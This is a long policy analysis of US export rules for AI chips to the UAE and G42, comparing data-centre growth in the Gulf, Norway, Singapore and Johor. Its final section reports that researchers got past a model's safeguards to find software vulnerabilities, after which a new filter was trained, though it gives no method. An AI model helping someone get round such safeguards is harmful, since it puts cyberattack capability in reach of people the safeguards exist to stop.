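Several accounts of the rule make it sound broader than it is. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Mattone (2026) wrote that G42 would buy the most advanced processors without limits, but also mentioned the nine-month deadline. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That description is nearly right for those two until April, because BIS set no cap on the number of chips, and a recipient that needs no licence is also not bound by the security conditions that BIS used to write into licences.

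BIS named only two companies, G42 and Core42, and their approval covers deliveries in the UAE, so a campus in Kenya or France would fall under whatever rules apply there. Just Security therefore overstates the approval when it writes that state-backed companies "like G42" can now buy millions of chips and build very large data centres at home and abroad. BIS also expressly excluded state-owned corporations from its approval for the UAE government, so an Emirati state utility or sovereign fund that wants its own AI chips still needs a licence. Morgan Lewis concludes that, for most buyers in the UAE, the rule has not made advanced computing goods any easier to import.

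BIS promises MGX a favourable review only in its introduction to the rule, not in the regulation itself, and MGX must still apply for a licence for each transaction. BIS also warned that being on the list does not override its separate bans on dangerous uses and users. A supplier that knows a chip is going on to a forbidden buyer breaks the law even if G42 is the customer.

A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has thirty days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review licence applications, has no stated role. This could make approval faster for a well-connected applicant. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record and American security interests case by case.

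Washington could withdraw the arrangement almost as easily as it granted it. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public, and this one took effect the day BIS released it, four days before its official publication. The UAE also has no general policy to fall back on. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. Each host state's access to chips will therefore depend largely on what it can negotiate for itself.

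BIS expects the change to spare exporters about fifty licence applications a year, and estimates that this will save $950 in paperwork. The number of applications is a poor measure of the change's importance, because one licence can cover tens of thousands of chips. For a developer planning a gigawatt of capacity, the main gain is being able to order hardware without worrying that a licensing official might delay it for a year.

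The rule may also help the UAE to invest in America. Morgan Lewis thinks the Emirati government might no longer have to notify the US committee that screens foreign investments when it buys some companies with sensitive technology. The benefit depends on eligibility for STA, so G42 does not get it.

### Two finished buildings

The first 200 megawatts are not yet running. In early December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that it had finished the two buildings that will provide them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It is now testing the site's power, cooling and other systems before customers can use them. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) adds that Khazna is preparing to hand over another 100 megawatts at a site separate from the campus, in the smaller emirate of Ajman.

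In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would be working before the end of the year, which is still just possible. That phase is 200 megawatts, or 4% of the whole campus, whereas the UAE's embassy in Washington had promised 500 megawatts in 2026. The pace is still respectable, given that Iran threatened to attack the site and the war disrupted ports and shipments of materials, but it is no faster than in Texas. Abu Dhabi's first buildings were only entering tests nearly nineteen months after the presidents unveiled the plan, while the Abilene site took sixteen months from the start of construction to operation.

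The number of chips that have arrived is less clear. At Just Security's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts would take about 70,000 Blackwell chips, twice as many as the Commerce Department cleared for G42 in 2025. Since July, G42, OpenAI and Oracle have been able to import the rest without seeking approval, so a shortage of licences should no longer delay the opening. The other 4.8 gigawatts are less certain and may not be built on the same site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE now plans a network of smaller, fortified sites.

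### The administration's reasons

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's value as a partner. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and said that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also said that the UAE was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, had over $1 trillion invested in the United States, and ran effective export controls. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the change would also create revenue for American companies, particularly in technology.

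The war best explains the timing. BIS had issued licences slowly for over a year, then removed the need for most of them five months after the strikes began. The war also helps explain the parts of the rule unrelated to AI, since BIS said that making it easier to send military goods to the Emirati armed forces would help them support American interests in the region. It explains the chip provisions less well. In May 2025, nine months before the war, the two governments had agreed in principle to supply chips to American operators and G42, and BIS described the new access as consistent with that agreement. The UAE's help probably persuaded Washington to keep an existing promise faster and more fully than it otherwise would have.

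Investment also mattered, because the Commerce Department reportedly raised the UAE's pledges before approving chips. But investment alone cannot have been enough, because Saudi Arabia had also promised up to $1 trillion and BIS did not move it to A:5.

The commercial interests of American companies explain much of the rule's design. BIS gave eight of them wider and longer-lasting permission than it gave any Emirati company, and the requirement that G42 become American would put the largest local operator under American control. This is a sensible way to use the Gulf's land and money for a government that wants American firms to supply the world's AI. It also makes the rule less generous to the UAE than the move to A:5 suggests.

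An article in Just Security says it is unclear what the United States received, since the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia. The article argues that control over compute could be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave it away with little public notice. It also warns that fewer licences will make it easier for Chinese users to reach the chips remotely, and that the American government will have less information and less legal authority if something goes wrong.

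Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, has disputed some of the criticism, though his company has an obvious interest in doing so. He called commentary on the decision "inaccurate" and said the decision would improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The critics are right that the UAE gave little that was new in July 2026, but it had already made substantial concessions by dropping Huawei in 2024 and accepting the security conditions on its first licences. The stronger criticism is that Washington can no longer use licences to set conditions on each shipment. Until April, it has to rely on the threat of taking G42 off the list, which is credible only if an American president is willing to offend an ally that helped in a war.

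### The Trump family's crypto company

The Trump family also has business ties with the Emirati officials who benefited. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake of about $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. The company issues a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used USD1 to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reports.

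Paying in this way is profitable for the issuer, which receives dollars for the tokens, invests them, and usually keeps the interest for as long as somebody holds the tokens. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify about it and the possible risks to national security. The White House has denied that the president has a conflict of interest, and World Liberty has denied that Sheikh Tahnoon's investment had anything to do with chips. Just Security says only that the family's ties "may also have helped".

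The order of events is consistent with a favour but does not prove one. The licences were slow to follow the investment, and the first approval for G42 covered a third of the chips it had requested. Saudi Arabia's Humain was approved for the same number at the same time. If Sheikh Tahnoon's stake was meant to buy preferential treatment, there was little sign of such treatment in 2025.

The events of July 2026 are harder to judge, because the UAE then received something that Saudi Arabia did not. The UAE's business ties with World Liberty could explain the difference, but so could its conspicuous support for the United States in the war or its removal of Huawei from G42's systems. The most awkward detail for the administration is the sentence about MGX, in which BIS singled out one investment company for a favourable review without saying why. MGX had given the president's family a large piece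 of business.

The president's family profits from dealings with an Emirati official whose companies need his government's approval for their chips. That is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed any decision. Outsiders have no good way to check whether BIS officials acted on the merits, and a later administration or Congress could cite the connection as grounds for reopening the deal. The UAE's investment may therefore have made its access to chips less secure in the long run.

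### The part that Emirati rules played

The two governments hardly mention light regulation in what they have published about these deals. When BIS discussed Emirati law, it praised its strictness, calling the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling trade in weapons and sensitive technology. The May 2025 framework promised tighter checks on customers, and Microsoft's agreement with G42 adopted American standards wholesale. The UAE got what it wanted on chips by adding rules, since advertising lax controls would have alarmed the officials who had to sign the licences.

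Microsoft does not mention permits or light regulation either when explaining its spending. It emphasises demand, and says that 59.4% of people in the UAE use generative AI, the highest share in the world. Companies seldom say they favour weak rules, so this omission does not prove that regulation played no part. But Microsoft was buying and installing chips in the UAE, mostly to serve customers there, well before the announcement of the five-gigawatt campus.

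Permissive rules probably helped indirectly. G42 could start building a campus at once, which gave OpenAI and Oracle a reason to want export licences for the UAE. BIS did mention that American companies regard the country as a "location of choice". Once American companies had billions of dollars at stake there, they could argue for access alongside the UAE.

The UAE's concentration of power seems to have mattered more than any particular exemption. Because Sheikh Tahnoon is national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX, he could agree to remove Huawei, promise money and accept American conditions without winning over a parliament or independent shareholders. This also led to the conflict-of-interest dispute, because he was negotiating for the state while he was a private investor in the American president's family business.

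Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf states or strategic partners. Applicants would then have to satisfy BIS about their export controls and get each company onto a list, and faster building permits would not help with either.

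## Have other states done as well with wealth or permissive rules?

The UAE has money, quick approvals, spare electricity and Washington's goodwill, so its experience alone cannot show which of them attracts data centres. Other states have only some of these advantages. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait are rich and put few obstacles in the way of projects their rulers want. Norway and Singapore are also rich, but stricter. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has far less public money, but for several years it approved data centres quickly.

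In the table, "light" means only that a developer can get a large site approved quickly and with few conditions. A host with light rules can still be strict about personal data or online speech.

| Host | State wealth | Rules for new sites | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Large | Light | 5 GW campus planned; first 200 MW built but not yet in service |
| Saudi Arabia | Large | Light | 467 MW of all kinds in early 2026; 3 GW for AI planned by 2030 |
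| Qatar | Large | Light | About 100 MW of all kinds in late 2024, some of it unfinished; $20 billion venture announced |
| Kuwait | Large | Fairly light | Very little |
| Norway | Large | Stricter | 230 MW AI site announced in 2025 |
| Singapore | Large | Strict | Over 1.4 GW of all kinds in 2024 |
| Johor | Small | Light at first, tighter since 2024 | A large share of Malaysia's 117 approved projects |

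### What Humain has announced and what it runs

Saudi Arabia resembles the UAE more closely than any other host, and its plans are nearly as large. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, September 2026) reported that the state AI company Humain intended to build 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. Two months later, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) gave the 2030 target as 3 gigawatts. The 3-gigawatt target is more than six times the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centres at the start of 2026. That capacity had already grown sevenfold since 2021.

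Humain's working AI sites are much smaller. Its Nvidia-powered cloud service had 1.1 megawatts in operation when it launched in September (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*). That is enough for fewer than 500 chips, if each needs as much power as those in Humain's next batch of the same hardware. Customers were using over 90% of the cluster, which is encouraging, but a cluster that small is easy to fill. The only customer Ismail names is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

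Humain has a second working system, built with the American companies AMD and Cisco. AMD (2026) announced in August that the system was serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" but did not give its size.

| Humain project | Plan | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | 35.1 MW by 2027 | 1.1 MW running |
| Venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 MW from 2027, up to 1 GW by 2030 | First systems running |
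| Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each by mid-2026 | A 100 MW site in Riyadh out to tender in October |
| Oxagon, in the new city of NEOM | 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase | Under construction |
| Expanded Nvidia deal | Up to 84 MW by August 2027 | Largely subject to final agreements |
| Data centre with xAI | About 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 AI chips | Announced in November 2025 |

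Humain's schedule for its Riyadh and Dammam sites has slipped. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had broken ground on both and would open them in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). In October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor to build 100 megawatts in Riyadh, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). This may be a different site from the one where work had begun. Even so, Humain launched its cloud with 1.1 megawatts, so it presumably did not have 100 megawatts running in each city by then.

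The building at Oxagon has made more progress. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) describes it as under construction and identifies Humain's partner, DataVolt, as a Saudi developer. American companies have announced larger projects. In November 2025 xAI and Humain presented plans for a Saudi data centre of about 500 megawatts. Amazon said in *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) that it and Humain planned to install and run up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh.

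EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that, under its October deal with Nvidia, Humain will first install 14 megawatts of current chips, starting in late 2026. In 2027 it would add 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of these in June, and Humain's own cloud would take the other 20 that summer. Both parts of the Vera Rubin phase depended on final agreements, and Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts were additional to its earlier targets or part of them. Adding up Saudi announcements is therefore likely to count some chips twice.

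### 600,000 chips announced, 35,000 approved

In November 2025, Humain said it would deploy 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. On the same day, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it to buy the equivalent of 35,000, about 6% of that total.

The comparison makes Humain's position look slightly worse than it was. The original plan, from May 2025, was for several hundred thousand chips over five years, all in Saudi Arabia, starting with 18,000. When the companies raised the total to 600,000, they also added sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Chips that stay in America need no export licence, and Humain did not say how it would divide the chips between the two countries. The 600,000 was also an upper limit on purchases up to 2028, while the approval was for immediate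 use.

In either case, Humain's allowance of 35,000 chips would fill only about 70 megawatts, based on the Middle East Institute's estimate that a gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips, or perhaps 100 megawatts on the higher estimate in Just Security. The October deal with Nvidia alone involves about 27,000 chips. If these are in addition to the first 18,000, Humain will need permission for more than 35,000, unless its American customer obtains a licence for its own share.

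Saudi Arabia would avoid much of this if it had the UAE's new status. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the kingdom, Israel and other Gulf states would "no doubt" seek a similar arrangement, and doubted that the United States could keep favouring the UAE over them. Saudi Arabia has not publicly announced a request, and in September it was still outside country group A:5. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". This makes sense, because the UAE's exemption covers named companies and Washington expects G42 to become American. But the state oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain, and the sovereign fund PIF kept the other 51%, so the Saudi state still controls the whole company.

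### A rich state that has to economise

Humain began as a project of PIF, which has assets of about $900 billion. PIF has told the companies it owns to rely on it less, although a fund that large ought to remove the shortage of money that delays data centres elsewhere. Humain is preparing to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for new data centres, according to Hancock. Kurt Davis, a debt adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, pointed out that a listing in 2029 would offer shares to the public before most of the spending has happened.

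PIF is cautious because the sums are so large. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, an eighth of PIF's assets. The state has lent far less. In November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide $667 million for chips, substations and grid connections, under a framework worth up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts. By Epoch AI's estimate, 250 megawatts full of AI chips would cost $9.5 billion. Alvarez & Marsal expect borrowing to cover about three-quarters of the $42 billion the kingdom would need by 2030 to complete half of its announced capacity. Even in a state this rich, banks will therefore have a large say in what gets built.

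Humain has also found a way to use Saudi money to attract tenants to the kingdom, which MGX's investments have not obviously done for Abu Dhabi. It plans a $10 billion venture capital fund that will back only companies that use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or employ people in Saudi Arabia. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. Soliman calls this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". This approach should work best with start-ups that have few other investors. Anthropic, which wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf, would presumably decline, and a developer that can raise $65 billion in one round would not need to accept such a condition for a share of $10 billion.

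Saudi Arabia has thus done worse than the UAE so far, with similar wealth and rules. This is partly because it started later. Abu Dhabi founded G42 in 2018, and Saudi Arabia founded Humain in 2025. The UAE also had spare nuclear power and, from July 2026, easier access to chips. The two states' permit rules do not differ enough to explain the gap.

### Qatar and Kuwait

Qatar's state AI company, Qai, has a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build data centres. If the venture spent all of that on fully equipped sites, it could pay for about half a gigawatt of capacity. The venture is still a financing plan, and no large AI developer has publicly signed on as its main tenant. Alexander reports that Qatar had about a tenth of the Gulf's data centre capacity at the end of 2024, or about 100 megawatts, counting sites under construction. The UAE and Saudi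 Arabia had about 40% each.

Qatar's small capacity may also be partly a choice, because it may want something different from its neighbours. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes Qatar's strategy as centred on language, with a government-backed project called Fanar that builds Arabic models. A state that wants good Arabic models for its schools and ministries needs far less compute than one that hopes to rent out gigawatts of capacity to American developers.

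Kuwait is a more useful case because its wealth has produced so little at home. Its sovereign fund put $6 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, 50% more than Qatar's, but Just Security notes that Kuwaiti AI ventures have struggled in their own country. Alexander partly blames a lack of interest among Kuwait's leaders. That is hard to test, because the easiest way to judge their interest is by whether data centres get built. Kuwait also had to schedule power cuts in 2024 and 2025 because summer demand exceeded supply. Without reliable power, it has little to offer developers, however easy its permits are to get.

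### Norway: a fund that stays abroad

The Norwegian state is one of the world's richest, and the country has the kind of site that AI companies want. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near the Arctic town of Narvik. The British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would build it as equal partners, starting with 230 megawatts of capacity. They aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and OpenAI said it intended to be one of the first customers. That September Microsoft agreed to pay $6.2 billion to rent capacity at Narvik for five years.

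Those are announcements, like Saudi Arabia's, but Norway attracted them without permissive rules. It applies the European Union's data protection law through the European Economic Area, and has required data centre operators to register with the authorities since 2025. Norway's attraction is its electricity, which is nearly free of carbon emissions and is cheap because the north has more hydropower than it can use or send south. The climate also keeps cooling costs down.

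Norway's wealth played almost no part either. Its oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, may invest only abroad, so it could not have paid for a substation in Narvik. A private industrial group and a foreign cloud company raised the money on the basis of their tenants' contracts. Finland has a similar climate and no comparable fund, yet it ranked third in the Carnegie model of where data centres are most valuable.

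Norway also has easy access to US chips, which Gulf states had to bargain for. It has long been in country group A:5, which the UAE joined in July 2026, and it is a founding member of NATO. A company building in Narvik could order its chips without worrying that the US government would block their export.

### Singapore turned data centres away

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres because they used so much of the country's electricity and land. It began accepting applications again in 2022, but only for very efficient sites. For every unit of power that reached the computers, a site could use no more than 0.3 units for cooling and everything else. In 2023 the government chose four bids totalling about 80 megawatts, including one from Microsoft and one from a partnership between the operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. In 2024 it promised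 at least another 300 megawatts, and in December 2025 it invited bids for at least 200.

These are small amounts by the standards of Abu Dhabi or Texas, but Singapore, a country smaller than New York City, already had over 1.4 gigawatts, three times what Saudi Arabia had in early 2026. Most of it was for ordinary cloud computing, banking and internet traffic, so it is weak evidence about where developers will train models, but it does show that a large industry can exist under strict rules. Companies competed for the 80 megawatts because Singapore has undersea cables, reliable courts and many customers nearby, none of which they could get by moving to a place with easier permits.

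### Johor took the overflow

Johor is close enough to Singapore to share most of those customers, and it has much more land. When Singapore stopped approving data centres, developers went to Johor instead. Malaysia made the move easy. In 2023 its national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, introduced a "green lane" meant to cut the wait for a large grid connection from three years or more to one.

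Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), compared with about $15 billion in Saudi data centres and digital infrastructure. It attracted RM123.5 billion, or roughly $30 billion, for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 alone, as reported by Mustaffa (2026) in *Sudden chill amid a boom*. Malaysian investment totals usually include approved but unfinished projects, so the gap in working capacity is probably narrower. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports 117 approved projects. The investors in Johor include Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. These companies invested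 their own money, so Malaysia did not need a sovereign fund to attract them.

Approvals in Johor became harder to get as the industry grew. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet applications, mainly for their use of water and power, and it rejected nearly 30% of them within months. A 2025 federal directive, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, requires anyone sending certain AI chips out of the country to give 30 days' notice if they have reason to suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction.

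### The rule that mattered to Johor was American

Much of the demand came from Chinese companies. The United States barred them from buying the best Nvidia chips, but until November 2026 it did not generally stop them from renting the same chips in someone else's data centre abroad. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

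This is the purest case of regulatory arbitrage here. A Chinese developer rented compute in Johor because American law treated chips there differently from chips in Shanghai. Malaysia's sites were so valuable because of a rule that Malaysia had not written and could not keep in place.

The US government closed most of the gap on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that rents a significant amount of compute to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports, so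 Microsoft can keep expanding in Johor, while a Malaysian operator with Chinese customers may not be able to.

Lenders reacted before the rule appeared. In mid-November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A Gulf state could have kept such projects going for a while with its own money. This may be the most important advantage of wealth, since projects in Johor depend on bankers who can withdraw at the first sign of trouble. But state money would not have supplied the chips, and a data centre cannot earn revenue without them.

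The Malaysian government has mostly gone along with Washington. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the new restrictions. A week earlier, the ministry had said it was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and the chips inside them, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported. The UAE also added controls to reassure American officials, but it did so before most of its chips arrived, whereas Malaysia has already attracted billions of dollars of investment that may depend on Chinese tenants.

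### What seven hosts can and cannot show

Kuwait is wealthy but has built almost no data centres, so wealth is not enough to attract them. It is not necessary either, since Johor's data centre industry grew faster than any Gulf host's, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund did not invest in Narvik. The Gulf states may need their wealth more than Johor did, because they have fewer customers nearby and must give companies another reason to come.

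States can attract data centres without light rules if they offer something else attractive enough, as Norway and Singapore do. The best evidence that light rules matter comes from comparing Singapore with Johor, which is a short drive away and serves many of the same customers. Construction in Johor grew rapidly after Singapore stopped approving new sites. But Johor also had cheaper land and electricity, so some projects would have moved there anyway. Its growth also depended on Singapore turning projects away, which a host cannot arrange for itself. Abu Dhabi has no such neighbour, so its best hope of a similar benefit is that Americans reject data centres on a large scale.

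Every host that attracted frontier AI projects had, or expected to get, a large supply of electricity and American permission for the chips. That pattern fits all seven cases better than wealth or light rules do, but it is partly true by definition, since an AI data centre can't run without power and chips.

Seven cases are too few to separate the causes. The hosts differ in at least five ways that could matter: wealth, rules, electricity, relations with the United States and distance from customers. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most seven. No two hosts differ only in their rules. Norway's rules, for example, are stricter than Saudi Arabia's, but Norway is also colder, safer and in NATO.

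The cases also influence one another. Singapore's refusals caused some of Johor's growth, and money from the UAE and Kuwait is funding data centres in America that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Singapore and Johor both tightened their rules because they had so many data centres. A simple comparison of countries could therefore wrongly suggest that strict rules attract the industry.

A better test would follow one host whose rules change while little else does. India's tax holiday for foreign operators may provide such a test. If investment rises there after the holiday takes effect, but not in similar countries without one, that would suggest the holiday attracted it. The November rule instead tests the effect of American permission, because it changed only who can get chips in Johor and left land, power and building permits there as they were. If Chinese-backed projects stop while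 Microsoft's continue, Johor's quick approvals will have mattered much less than the gap in American law.

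## Do home-country and market rules follow companies abroad?

Chinese developers got around an American rule by renting in Johor, but many other rules follow a company abroad. How much a host country can lighten a company's obligations depends on what each law applies to. Planning law applies to land, so a company avoids it by building elsewhere. Other laws apply to the chip, the company, the AI model or the market where the company sells the model, so they still apply after a move. They include most of the laws written specifically for advanced AI.

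### Where the chips go and who owns the buyer

American export law applies outside the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover American-made goods wherever they are, including when they are re-exported, for example from Dubai to Shanghai, or transferred within one country, as in a sale between two companies in Abu Dhabi. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, usually 25%. Under the "foreign direct product rule", they cover some goods with no American parts if the factory used certain American technology or equipment. This matters for AI because Nvidia chips can be shipped from Taiwan to the UAE without passing through the United States.

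A host cannot repeal these rules, and helping companies break them would put its own supply of chips at risk. But it can make the rules harder to enforce, because American officials usually need the host government's consent to check that chips are still in the right building.

Exporters also have to find out who owns the buyer. Since November 2023 they have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule moved most of this requirement into a worldwide licensing system in January 2025. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the new system, some exporters were unsure whether the earlier requirement still applied.

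On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that American licence requirements for advanced chips cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The UAE can register a Shanghai company's Dubai subsidiary, lease it land and connect it to the grid, but a supplier still needs an American licence to send it the chips. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) gives the UAE, Singapore and Malaysia as examples of places where this applies.

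The supplier would probably not get the licence. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers in third countries. The same rule introduced case-by-case review for some less powerful chips going to China itself, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of buying those chips at home than in Dubai.

BIS was more lenient about hardware already in place. Genuine data centre operators may keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), this includes operators that may have received chips without a valid licence.

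A rule about ownership works only if exporters can find out who the owner is. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) advises them to trace each customer's ultimate owners, which is harder in a country that lets companies keep their owners secret. A Chinese developer could also pay a foreign company to train its model instead of acquiring the chips itself. BIS can act against some of these arrangements by putting the foreign company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that BIS can do so even if nobody has violated an export rule.

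### American warrants for data abroad

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeal court sided with the company in 2016. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

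American investigators could therefore use a warrant to obtain Emirati users' conversations with an American company's chatbot, even if the data never left Abu Dhabi. They still need a warrant or another legal order for each request, and encrypted data is of little use to them if only the customer has the key.

Emirati law might forbid the company from handing over the same data. The CLOUD Act lets providers challenge an order on those grounds, but only if the other country has a data-access agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. In other cases, American courts weigh the two countries' interests. A host country cannot remove the American claim to the data, but it can spare its tenants this conflict by giving up its own claim, as Saudi Arabia's draft hub law would partly do.

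A change of ownership can extend that claim. If G42 becomes an American company, as BIS expects under the July 2026 rule, American investigators could probably demand data it holds for foreign governments in its "digital embassies".

An American developer that moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi to escape US regulation would lose more than it gained, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives American companies easier access to chips than it gives Emirati companies.

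### A "tremendous tax"

At a news conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said the United States would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said they could, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump feared China would "take all of them" and mentioned a proposed site in Finland that his administration would not let proceed.

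Trump gave no rate, start date or legal authority, and said he had not yet told his own officials. He aimed much of his argument at Americans who don't want data centres near their homes. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*, connects this argument to the midterm elections, in which voters had shown considerable hostility to the pace of construction. Trump told communities to bargain with the developers instead, saying "Make them pay you" (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026).

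No bill, order or proposed rate appears to have followed by early December. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which Democrats won in the midterms, so Trump would need either their votes or a broad reading of an existing law. Restricting chips would be easier, because BIS could remove American companies from the UAE's approved list as quickly as it added them, without Congress's approval.

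Even a modest tax could change where companies build. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site in the UAE is worth about $350 million more than an American one. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a site of that size costs about $3.8 billion, so a one-off tax of roughly 9% of that cost would cancel the UAE's advantage.

The reach of a tax on American companies that build abroad would depend on who counts as the builder. G42 is building Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, so the tax might miss both American companies. Developers would then have a reason to rent from Gulf landlords instead of building, which would itself be regulatory arbitrage. If G42 became an American company, however, it could owe the tax on its own campus.

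Gulf governments do not seem to have answered Trump publicly. In the regional press, MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described an added policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects, while Essaid saw a possible opening for Gulf technology companies. These views are compatible, because a tax would hurt data centre owners that need American tenants but could help Gulf cloud companies that compete with those tenants, if they could still get chips.

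### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

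The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers in Abu Dhabi had been unable to use either model for nearly three weeks, and the Emirati government could have done nothing about it.

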